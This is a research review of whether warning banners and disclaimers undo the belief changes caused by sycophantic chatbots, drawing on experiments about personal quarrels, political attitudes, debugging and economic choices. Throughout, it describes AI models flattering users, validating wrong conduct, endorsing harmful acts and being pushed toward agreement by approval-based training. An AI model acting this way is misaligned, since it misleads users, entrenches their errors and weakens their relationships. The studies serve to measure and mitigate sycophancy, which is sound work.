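# Why disclaimers fail to undo beliefs that AI agreement has reinforced

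## What are AI disclaimers, and what would it take for one to work?

An AI disclaimer is a general notice about an AI system, such as the line under a chat window reminding users that the system can make mistakes. It covers everything the system writes rather than any particular claim. Some recent disclaimers concern sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users whether or not they are right.

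Suppose a woman leaves a friend out of a weekend trip, and he finds out and gets angry. She describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which replies that her choice made sense and that she did nothing wrong. Throughout the conversation, a banner above the chat reads, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." This wording comes from *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which people saw the banner while talking about their own conflicts to a chatbot that had been instructed to take their side. To undo the chatbot's effect on her, the banner has to change how she thinks about the trip, not just lower her opinion of the chatbot.

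### Agreeing with a claim and approving of conduct

Sycophancy covers at least two behaviors. One is agreement with a factual claim. In an example from *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a user writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the model confirms it. Anyone can look up the answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) adds the condition that the model must echo a false claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise have given, as when it accepts that 18 − 12 = 5. Under that condition, a model that confirms Sydney because it does not know the capital is not being sycophantic.

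Validation of the user's conduct is harder to measure, because there is no reference answer for who was right in a quarrel. For *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer blameless, and had GPT-4o (an OpenAI model) retell each story from the wrongdoer's side. In 2025, they asked eleven models to judge both versions. A model with consistent standards should clear only one party, but on average the models cleared both in 48% of the pairs. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama-3-8B. Some retellings may have made the wrongdoer look better than the original did, but that would not easily explain why the rate varied so much between models given the same stories.

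A model that shows more of one behavior does not necessarily show more of the other, so a developer who has fixed one has not necessarily fixed both. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o was highly sycophantic and Gemini was the least sycophantic, the reverse of what an earlier study of factual agreement had reported.

Training on approval encourages both. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes how this affects agreement. In its idealized model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors higher rewards. If a chatbot agrees with a false claim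 half the time, and every agreeing answer gets one unit more reward than every correcting one, training with β at 1 raises the odds of agreement from 1:1 to about 2.7:1, so the chatbot now agrees 73% of the time.

Whether raters prefer agreement depends on the question. For each of many prompts containing a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the top-scoring answer out of many made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Raw preference data show a smaller tilt toward validation. In the advice conversations that Cheng and colleagues examined, 38% of the answers people preferred validated the user, compared with 33% of the answers they rejected.

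In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

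Users may punish disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested one model under four sets of instructions. When simulated users pressed it to abandon its answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. Yet real users found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the version with no special instructions, which was already fairly agreeable.

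### Where disclaimers sit among the remedies

Model-side mitigations for sycophancy change the AI's training, instructions or input processing in order to change its answers, while interface-side mitigations change what surrounds the answers.

| When | Model | Interface |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Retraining so that agreement with false claims earns less reward | A notice in the terms of service; prebunking, which shows people a misleading technique and how to answer it |
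| During | An instruction to judge claims on their merits; rewriting the user's message in the third person before it reaches the model | A banner, a reminder, a second opinion, a pause |
| After | A fresh answer from a less agreeable model, if the user asks again | A correction, which tells the user that a specific claim is false or unsupported |

When OpenAI withdrew its update, later users got a better model, but the withdrawal did nothing for people who had already acted on the withdrawn model's encouragement. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, make a similar distinction for factual errors. Fixes to the system take effect before the user sees the answer, whereas disclaimers and labels leave the answer unchanged and try to influence how the user responds to it. A disclaimer therefore relies on the user to discount the answer,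 or give it less weight because of its source, when she has just heard something she likes.

Companies' disclaimers are short. ChatGPT's standard one reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* includes "Please check important information." Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* advises people not to rely on Claude as their only source. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, is much blunter in its terms of service, as reproduced by the document tracker ConductAtlas: "Treat everything it says as fiction." An AI disclosure only tells users that they are talking to an AI. A New York Senate bill on companion chatbots would require operators to repeat one every three hours in a long conversation.

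None of these mentions agreement. Only a sycophancy warning does, like the banner over the quarrel. Sycophantic errors favor the user's view, while a notice about mistakes covers errors in either direction. Someone who remembers only that chatbots make mistakes therefore has no special reason to doubt the answer that pleased her.

Notices about mistakes also repeat what most people already believe. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025 and found that 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings and reacted better to advice to check results. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises two other possible problems to investigate: people may stop noticing a warning they see every day, or they may take it as a sign of candor and trust the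 system more.

### Four things a disclaimer might change

The banner might make the woman notice that the chatbot is siding with her because it sides with everyone. It might also lead her to rate the chatbot as less objective or less trustworthy. She might become less sure that she treated her friend fairly, or apologize to him. Her ratings measure how she perceives the chatbot, while its influence on her shows in her beliefs, confidence, intentions and what she does about the friendship.

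People don't always notice when a chatbot is adapting to their opinions, and its tone affects whether they do. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adapted to their opinions or kept a balanced view, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Adapting lowered trust when the tone was complimentary but raised it when the tone was neutral. It seems that compliments make people notice the adapting, while agreement in a neutral tone passes for an honest opinion. A warning is therefore most useful when the chatbot's tone is neutral.

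But a user can notice, lower her rating of the chatbot and still keep the belief. The chatbot probably gave her reasons, such as that she needed a rest or that the friend is exhausting on trips. Those reasons do not become false when she learns that the chatbot is agreeable, and she may have held them before she opened the chat. Her rating of the chatbot and her view of the trip are separate judgments. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophancy warning shifted ratings of the chatbot but did not reliably shift people's views of their own conflicts.

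Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which measures aimed at the source made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation. They also found that nearly every study in their review measured reliance on the AI's answer, while few measured skepticism directly. When a study measures only reliance and finds no change, it is hard to tell whether people missed the warning or read it and relied on the answer anyway. Naveed and Fain measured ratings, opinions and confidence separately, and the results differed. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the accurate one received lower ratings, did not significantly change how often people switched opinions, and made a drop in confidence more likely.

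The evidence about what people do is even more indirect. Researchers usually ask about intentions minutes after the chat ends, and people who say they intend to apologize may not do it. About three quarters of those who answered Kelley and colleagues' question about checking AI output also said they check it at least some of the time, but the researchers did not observe whether they did.

### Reading effect sizes and null results

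Experiments on these outcomes use different scales, so researchers often report a standardized effect, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread of scores). If people rate a chatbot's objectivity from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a warning lowers the average from 5.0 to 4.7, then d is 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. About 56% of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would give a lower rating than a randomly chosen person who did not, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

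A 95% confidence interval is a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of repeated studies. For two groups of n people each, the interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(2/n) to either side of the estimate. That is 0.11 with 650 people per group. With 50 per group, about the number Naveed and Fain had for each version of their chatbot in the opinion study, it is 0.39 for a single rating. Each of their participants discussed three topics, which narrows the interval somewhat. They found no difference in opinion change, but their data don't rule out a fairly large one.

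When an interval includes zero, the study has not detected an effect. To show that any effect is negligible, researchers must decide beforehand the smallest effect worth having, and the whole interval must fall below it. Ibrahim and colleagues chose d = 0.15 before collecting data. With that threshold, an interval from −0.05 to +0.10 (counting improvement as positive) supports the claim that a warning does next to nothing. An interval from −0.05 to +0.30 also includes zero, but it doesn't support that claim because a useful effect remains possible. With 650 people per group, the estimate itself has to be below about 0.04 for the whole interval to fall below 0.15.

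To show that a warning changed trust more than belief, a researcher has to test the difference between the two effects, because one can be statistically significant and the other not even when the estimates are nearly the same. For example, a warning might change trust by 0.12, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.23, and belief by 0.09, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.20. Only the change in trust is statistically significant, but the estimates differ by just 0.03.

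A warning can also show no effect because people hardly relied on the advice. Kıyak and colleagues, in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases. After each student chose a diagnosis, feedback credited to ChatGPT argued for the other one, with or without the standard warning. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, which summarizes the trial, reports that the warning made no meaningful difference and that the students gave the advice much less weight than people in comparable studies usually do. The feedback also contradicted the students, so the trial is weak evidence about users who trust a chatbot because it agrees with them.

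### What a disclaimer cannot supply

Logically, even a disclaimer that people notice, believe and apply can only cancel the effect of the AI's agreement. Say the woman was 60% confident that she had treated her friend fairly, and the chatbot's agreement raised that to 75%. If she follows the banner fully, she gives the agreement no weight and returns to 60%. She has no reason to drop to 40%, because the banner appears whether or not she was fair and so isn't evidence that she was unfair. If she had started at 90%, fully discounting the agreement would return her to 90%.

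To lower her confidence further, she needs information about the quarrel itself, such as her friend's account of what she had promised him. A correction or a better answer from the chatbot can provide that kind of information.

A disclaimer should therefore be judged by whether it returns people to the beliefs they would have held without the AI's agreement. To test this, researchers need to compare people who talk to a neutral chatbot with people who talk to a sycophantic one, with and without a disclaimer. Without the neutral group, they cannot tell how much influence there was to undo. They should also study users who were right. The disclaimer appears above sound advice as well as flattery, so a user who discounts everything below it will lose some justified confidence.

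## How much does an agreeing AI change what people believe?

Whether a disclaimer can undo the AI's influence depends partly on how large that influence is, and estimates from experiments in 2025 and 2026 vary widely. People who discussed a quarrel with an agreeing chatbot ended up much surer of themselves than people whose chatbot disapproved. Political conversations with an agreeing chatbot shifted attitudes by a few percentage points. In a large set of mostly economic decisions, an ordinary chatbot sided with its users and still drew them away from their first inclinations. Much of the variation comes from what each team compared the agreeing AI with.

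### Quarrels with other people

The best-known evidence is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by much of the team behind *ELEPHANT*. The researchers first measured how often eleven models endorsed what a user had done or was thinking of doing, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The researchers also gave the models thousands of statements about harmful acts such as lying and forging a signature. Of the replies that took a side, 47% endorsed the act.

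Three experiments with 2,405 people in the US then tested the effects of such endorsement. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit readers had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a single reply that either endorsed or criticized the behavior. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a live chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to take the user's side or to disapprove. The side-taking version endorsed users about as often as commercial systems do.

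After the live chat, people whose chatbot had agreed with them rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a 7-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75). Based on the widths of those intervals, the differences are roughly 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations. The gaps in feeling "in the right" were larger for the imagined quarrels, at 2.07 and 1.55 points, perhaps because people reading about someone else's quarrel have little to go on except the reply. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. Writing a message is closer to behavior than giving a rating, though nobody sent the messages.

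The live-chat figures apply to ambiguous and fairly low-stakes conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint of the same title, explain that they prompted people to recall such conflicts partly to leave room for opinions to change. Someone who has been certain for years that her brother cheated her may be harder to influence in either direction.

A bigger problem is that none of the three experiments had a neutral condition. The 1.03-point difference combines any increase from agreement with any decrease from disapproval, and the data can't separate the two. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. So the experiments don't show how large an effect a disclaimer would have to undo for the woman who left her friend out of the trip.

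One of the imagined-quarrel experiments included an early test of AI disclosure. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although the replies were identical. Participants who were told it came from an AI trusted the source less, rated its answer lower, and rated its integrity 1.09 points lower. But the label had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it didn't significantly change the effect of agreement on either. A warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference to those judgments either.

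Agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. If that belief caused the stronger effect, a warning that weakened it should help. But the researchers did not control who found the adviser objective. Participants often described the agreeing chatbot as "objective," "fair" or "honest," and people may call an answer objective because it pleases them.

### Political opinions

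Effects on political attitudes have been measured better, because one team compared both agreeing and disagreeing chatbots with a control conversation on an unrelated topic. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short chat with GPT-4o. The chatbot validated one group's views on gun control, questioned another group's, and had no special instructions for a third. The control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

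According to figures quoted in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), the agreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the control conversation did. The two chatbots were therefore about 5 points apart on extremity, and agreement accounted for slightly more than half of that gap. Without the control group, the effect of agreement would have looked nearly twice as large. The split may be different for quarrels, but it shows how much the lack of a neutral condition can distort an estimate.

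GPT-4o without special instructions did not make people's views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to. The shift toward more extreme views therefore came from a chatbot told to validate people, which may be more one-sided about gun control than the chatbot most people use.

To separate the effects of facts and validation, the third experiment compared chatbots that gave facts with chatbots that only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots gave facts, agreement left people with more extreme views than disagreement did. Iyer reports no such difference when they gave none. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This is a problem for warnings about flattery, because a user might discount the compliments but still keep a list of accurate facts that all support one side, and those facts seem to be what changes opinions.

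Rathje and colleagues also found that people saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. After talking to an agreeing chatbot, people were more likely to think they were better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy.

### Mistakes in a technical task

Errors are easier to establish in a technical task. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) asked 24 undergraduates with some knowledge of machine learning to fix two small prediction programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used an agreeing chatbot for one program and a correcting chatbot for the other. In both cases, a second model inferred what the student had misunderstood and passed this to the chatbot. The agreeing chatbot had instructions to go along with the misunderstanding, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected it.

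Before and after each task, the students rated twelve statements about the program on a scale from confidently false to confidently true. When the researchers weighted each answer by the student's confidence, accuracy was significantly worse after the agreeing chatbot. A simple count of correct beliefs showed no significant difference, so the effect was mainly on how confident students were in their right and wrong beliefs. The effect on the programs themselves was much clearer: students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's score with the correcting chatbot, but only 5% with the agreeing one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely between students, and the sample was small, with 24 people from one university.

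The comparison is again with a chatbot that pushed back, and it depended on students stating their beliefs. In pilot sessions, people who asked open-ended questions, such as what was wrong with the code, gave the chatbot little to agree with, and the two versions behaved alike. The researchers therefore had students write down their hypotheses before opening the chat. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports a related effect in a rule-discovery puzzle.

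### A sycophantic chatbot that narrowed the gap

The main contrary result comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). They gave 1,510 US adults ten tasks each from a set of thirty, which included investing money, forecasting earnings, estimating a tax bill, dividing a sum with a stranger and rating a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. The set came from an earlier study, so they could not pick tasks that favored a particular result. Most tasks involved real payments.

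Each participant first said which way they were leaning, for example toward sending a stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount." They then either decided immediately, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Everyone did all three, on different tasks. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it favored the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side. It also tended to agree with and flatter people in all thirty tasks.

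To measure its effect, the researchers took the average final choice of people leaning up on each task (toward sending more, say) and subtracted the average final choice of people leaning down. If agreement reinforces people's inclinations, a conversation should widen this gap. The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a chat and shrank by 0.22, or about a fifth, after a conversation with the ordinary chatbot (confidence interval roughly 0.15 to 0.28). People leaning up chose 0.11 standard deviations lower, and people leaning down chose 0.10 higher.

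The gap narrowed at least marginally significantly in ten individual tasks and widened in only one, which asked how much people would pay for coffee. Yet of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

The 0.22 figure depends somewhat on how one treats three tasks with only two choices. Even random switching in these tasks brings the groups closer together, because people can switch only toward the other side. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with how certain people were about which option was better, the narrowing fell to 0.13 but remained statistically significant.

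The gap most likely narrowed because the chatbot also told people useful things. In tasks with a correct answer, a conversation with it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The gap narrowed more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts. Regular AI users also converged more than occasional users did, possibly because they expected the chatbot to agree with them and discounted it.

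Instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic removed most of the narrowing. That version drew 77% of its arguments from the user's side. Compared with no chat, the gap changed by −0.03 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.10 to +0.04. This null result leaves room for a little narrowing but rules out all but a very slight average widening.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Agreeing AI compared with | Agreement | Subject and outcome | Result |
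|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A disapproving AI | Instructed, at roughly commercial levels | Own quarrels; judgments and intentions | 1.03 points more "in the right," 0.49 less willing to repair |
| Rathje and colleagues | A chat about pets | Instructed | Political attitudes | 2.68 percentage points more extreme |
| Rathje and colleagues | A chat about pets | Default | Political attitudes | No significant increase in extremity |
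| Bo and colleagues | A correcting AI | Instructed | Technical beliefs and performance | Less accurate beliefs, little improvement in the program |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Default | Thirty decisions; choices | Gap narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Instructed | Thirty decisions; choices | No detectable change in the gap |

The choice of comparison can change the answer even within one dataset. In the decision experiment, the gap was 0.18 standard deviations wider after a chat with the extra-sycophantic AI than after a chat with the ordinary one, but on average no wider than with no chat at all. The experiments on quarrels and debugging compared chatbots only with each other and had no group that went without a chat.

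Whether a chatbot agreed by default or because it was instructed to also explains part of the pattern. In both politics and the thirty decisions, ordinary chatbots did not push people further in the direction they already favored. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including several released in 2026, and all of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, so that chatbot was not unusually blunt. None was as sycophantic as the chatbot instructed to agree.

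But this isn't enough to dismiss the result on quarrels, because the agreeing chatbot in that study endorsed people about as often as commercial products do. The subject probably matters more here. A chatbot asked about a tax bill can apply the tax schedule correctly whichever way the user leans. When the question is about a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, so it can't report what the other person remembers. Cheng and colleagues also found that agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective at all. The conversation may therefore contain little independent information to offset the agreement.

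The decision experiment does not directly support this explanation, since moral tasks showed about as much narrowing as the others. But deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger is not much like deciding whether one has wronged a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could have stronger effects when the topic is tied to people's identities, and they cite the studies of politics and personal conflict as suggestive evidence.

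The difference between attitudes and choices seems less important. The decision experiment also asked how sure people were that the right answer lay on the side they had first favored, and the ordinary chatbot did not move the two groups further apart on that question either. This counts against the explanation that agreement made people feel surer without changing what they did. People did become more confident that their final choice was the best one for them, but some of that confidence was justified because their answers had improved.

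None of these teams compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot for people discussing their own quarrels, the comparison that would be most useful to someone designing a disclaimer. For now, the effect a disclaimer would have to undo is uncertain in personal conflicts and small in political conversations, and there may be none for the average economic decision made with an ordinary chatbot. People who were persuaded by a disclaimer to disregard the chatbot entirely would lose the gain in accuracy.

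### Whether users' ratings reveal the influence

Companies can't rely on satisfaction scores to find harmful sycophancy, because people don't always think less of a chatbot that has misled them. The debugging students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no difference between them, although one had left their programs almost unimproved.

Preference for agreement has limits. In the experiments on quarrels and politics, people preferred a chatbot that agreed with them to one that opposed them. In the thirty decisions, where the alternative was an ordinary and already agreeable chatbot, people rated the extra-sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a 5-point scale. These differences are too small to say that people disliked it. They suggest that companies have little to gain from making chatbots even more agreeable,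 but not that users would welcome a less agreeable one.

People seem to reward the feeling of support. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 people, one of them lasting three weeks, for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They found that when people could choose among response styles, most picked the sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not for the quality of its advice.

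In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain reported in November 2026, people's ratings of the chatbot were less closely tied to its influence. Average trust was 3.73 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the ordinary one, yet opinion ratings changed in 36% to 39% of discussions with every version. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% of those with the ordinary one, but the overall test for differences between versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Opinions moved further from neutral in 19% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 26% to 28% with the others. These last figures are only descriptive, but they are consistent with the idea that people rate a chatbot lower for challenging them.

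The difference between ratings and influence is clearer in voice conversations. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then talked for about ten minutes to GPT-4o, which had instructions to hold one position, the opposite position or none. A control group recorded their own views instead. Another model, checked against human coders, marked a conversation as sycophantic if the chatbot had reinforced the person's opinion and avoided any real challenge.

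About nine in ten conversations met that description. People in those conversations felt that the chatbot shared more of their views, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive. Sycophancy had no detectable association with how far opinions shifted on average. That average is a poor test of reinforcement, because agreement should push people on the two sides in opposite directions. When Frantzi and colleagues accounted for people's starting opinions, they found no significant evidence that sycophantic conversations moved people further toward their own side, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

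This is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns people to an agreeing chatbot. Only about a tenth of the conversations were free of sycophancy, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The uncertainty around the average association is also about as large as some of the shifts the researchers detected.

The result is firmer for the positions that the researchers did assign. The chatbot arguing that feminism had not gone far enough moved opinions by 0.96 points relative to the control group, while the one arguing that it had gone too far moved them by 0.38. People rated the two about equally persuasive.

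## Do warnings about sycophancy reduce its influence?

Warnings probably don't reduce sycophancy's influence by much, at least when they appear as a banner. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who saw a sycophancy warning trusted the chatbot slightly less but judged their own quarrels much as people who saw no warning did, though the data don't rule out a modest benefit. Everyone in the experiment talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so the results don't show how much of its influence the warning removed. Warnings also failed in a study of biased autocomplete, which included people who wrote without AI. They have worked better against chatbots meant to change people's minds.

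### The banner experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 2,800 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and analyzed data from 2,610. Each person read up to four descriptions of ambiguous disputes about relationship boundaries, interfering in someone else's business, excluding someone, and making someone uncomfortable. Those who had been through something very similar then discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who recognized none of the disputes left the study.

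Everyone used the same chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o. It was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable," and not to suggest any action, such as apologizing, unless the user asked about it. The chatbot was therefore unlikely to mention making amends to people who never raised the idea themselves.

The groups differed only in the banner above the chat, which stayed on the screen throughout. One group had no banner, and a second saw an AI disclosure, "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw the sycophancy warning that the chatbot was AI and might agree with them even when they were wrong. The last group saw an extended warning, which added that this behavior "has been shown to have negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being."

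After the chat, people rated the chatbot and then said, on a 7-point scale, whether their own behavior in the dispute was right or wrong. To measure repair intent, the researchers asked people whether they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves so it wouldn't happen again.

The table gives each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations. Parentheses show the 95% confidence intervals for the last two outcomes. A helpful banner would lower people's sense of being in the right and raise their intention to repair.

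| Outcome | AI disclosure | Sycophancy warning | Extended warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Perceived answer quality | Not significant | Not significant | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
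| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Repair intent | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

Moral trust is roughly the belief that the chatbot is honest and means well, and performance trust is the belief that it is competent and reliable. The sycophancy warning lowered moral trust the most, which makes sense for a message about a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear, but even that effect was small.

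Extending the warning to mention harm to relationships and well-being added little. The extended warning lowered ratings of the answers' quality, but it had no larger effect than the shorter warning on trust, objectivity or the likelihood of returning. It also didn't make people more willing to repair the relationship.

A warning that leaves each conversation just as influential could still reduce the total influence if it led people to have fewer conversations. But the researchers asked people how likely they were to use the chatbot again and did not observe whether they did. A company that earns money from frequent use also has little reason to want people to use its chatbot less.

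### Does the null result pass its own test?

The usual summary of this experiment is that warnings do not reduce sycophancy's influence. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that a result would support that claim only if its confidence interval excluded a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations or more.

Only two of the six results clearly meet that standard. For repair intent, the interval ends at a benefit of 0.14 under the AI disclosure and 0.09 under the extended warning. For feeling in the right, the AI disclosure's interval ends at 0.15, at the threshold. The other three intervals include benefits of up to 0.19 for feeling in the right under the sycophancy warning, 0.20 for feeling in the right under the extended warning, and 0.17 for repair intent under the sycophancy warning.

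The plain sycophancy warning, the banner that tests the idea most directly, does not meet the standard on either outcome. The researchers detected no benefit from it but did not show that any benefit is negligible.

The three results are inconclusive partly because of sample size. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.15, but ruling one out takes more people. With about 650 people per group, even a banner with no effect would produce an interval reaching past 0.15 about one time in four. The inconclusive results are therefore weak evidence that the warnings worked.

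The two explicit warnings can reasonably be combined because the extended version contains the shorter one word for word. Their average effect on feeling in the right is a reduction of about 0.085, with a rough interval from a reduction of 0.18 to an increase of 0.01. Their average effect on repair intent is an increase of about 0.025, with an upper limit of about 0.12. The warnings may have made people slightly less sure that they were in the right, but probably did very little for their willingness to make amends.

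If the true effect on feeling in the right is about 0.08, showing that it falls below 0.15 would take roughly 1,600 people per group. Asking the question before the chat as well as after it would be an easier improvement. Ibrahim and colleagues asked it only afterwards, so initial differences in how people felt about their disputes widened the intervals.

The case against a plain AI disclosure is stronger because a second experiment had the same result. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and any effect of an AI label on its persuasiveness was smaller than 0.15 standard deviations. In every group, including those who saw no label, 98–99% of people said they were talking to an AI chatbot. The EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI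 since August 2, 2026.

### How large is the gap between perception and influence?

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people perceive the chatbot without reducing its influence, but their results support a weaker claim. Under the sycophancy warning, perceived objectivity fell by 0.11, which is statistically significant, and participants' sense of being in the right fell by 0.08, which is not. The two drops are almost the same size, and the researchers did not test the difference between them.

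The gap is more convincing for moral trust, which fell by 0.18. But none of the changes in perception were large, so a large change in influence was unlikely. If ratings of objectivity had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the warning lowered them by about a sixth of a point on a 7-point scale, and most people who saw it must still have thought the chatbot about as objective as they would have otherwise. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if people were thoroughly convinced that the chatbot was flattering them.

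An intervention that changed perception more would be a better test. If it lowered perceived objectivity by 0.5 standard deviations but people's sense of being in the right by only 0.08, the gap would be much harder to dispute.

### How much of the influence did the warning remove?

The larger sycophancy's influence was, the less an effect of 0.08 standard deviations matters. Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't measure that influence because they had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot. The closest available comparison is a similar live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which people who talked to agreeing and disapproving chatbots differed by roughly 0.6 standard deviations in how right they felt and 0.25 in their willingness to repair the relationship.

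Relative to those gaps, the sycophancy warning removed about 13% of the influence on people's sense of being in the right, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about a third. For repair intent, the estimate is about a quarter, with an upper limit of about two thirds. This comparison is rough because the harm and the warning's effect were measured in different experiments.

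The comparison probably also understates the share of agreement's effect that the warning removes, because some of the gap must come from the disapproving chatbot making people less sure of themselves. If agreement accounts for only half of the gap, the warning's shares double. The estimate for feeling in the right rises to about a quarter, with an upper limit above 60%, and the upper limit for repair intent exceeds the whole effect of agreement.

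The threshold of 0.15 looks too lenient for repair intent, because a benefit of that size would close 60% of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found. A banner could fall just short of the threshold and still undo most of the damage. The extended warning gives the strongest negative result for repair intent, since its interval allows for a benefit of at most 0.09, but even a benefit of that size would close more than a third of the gap.

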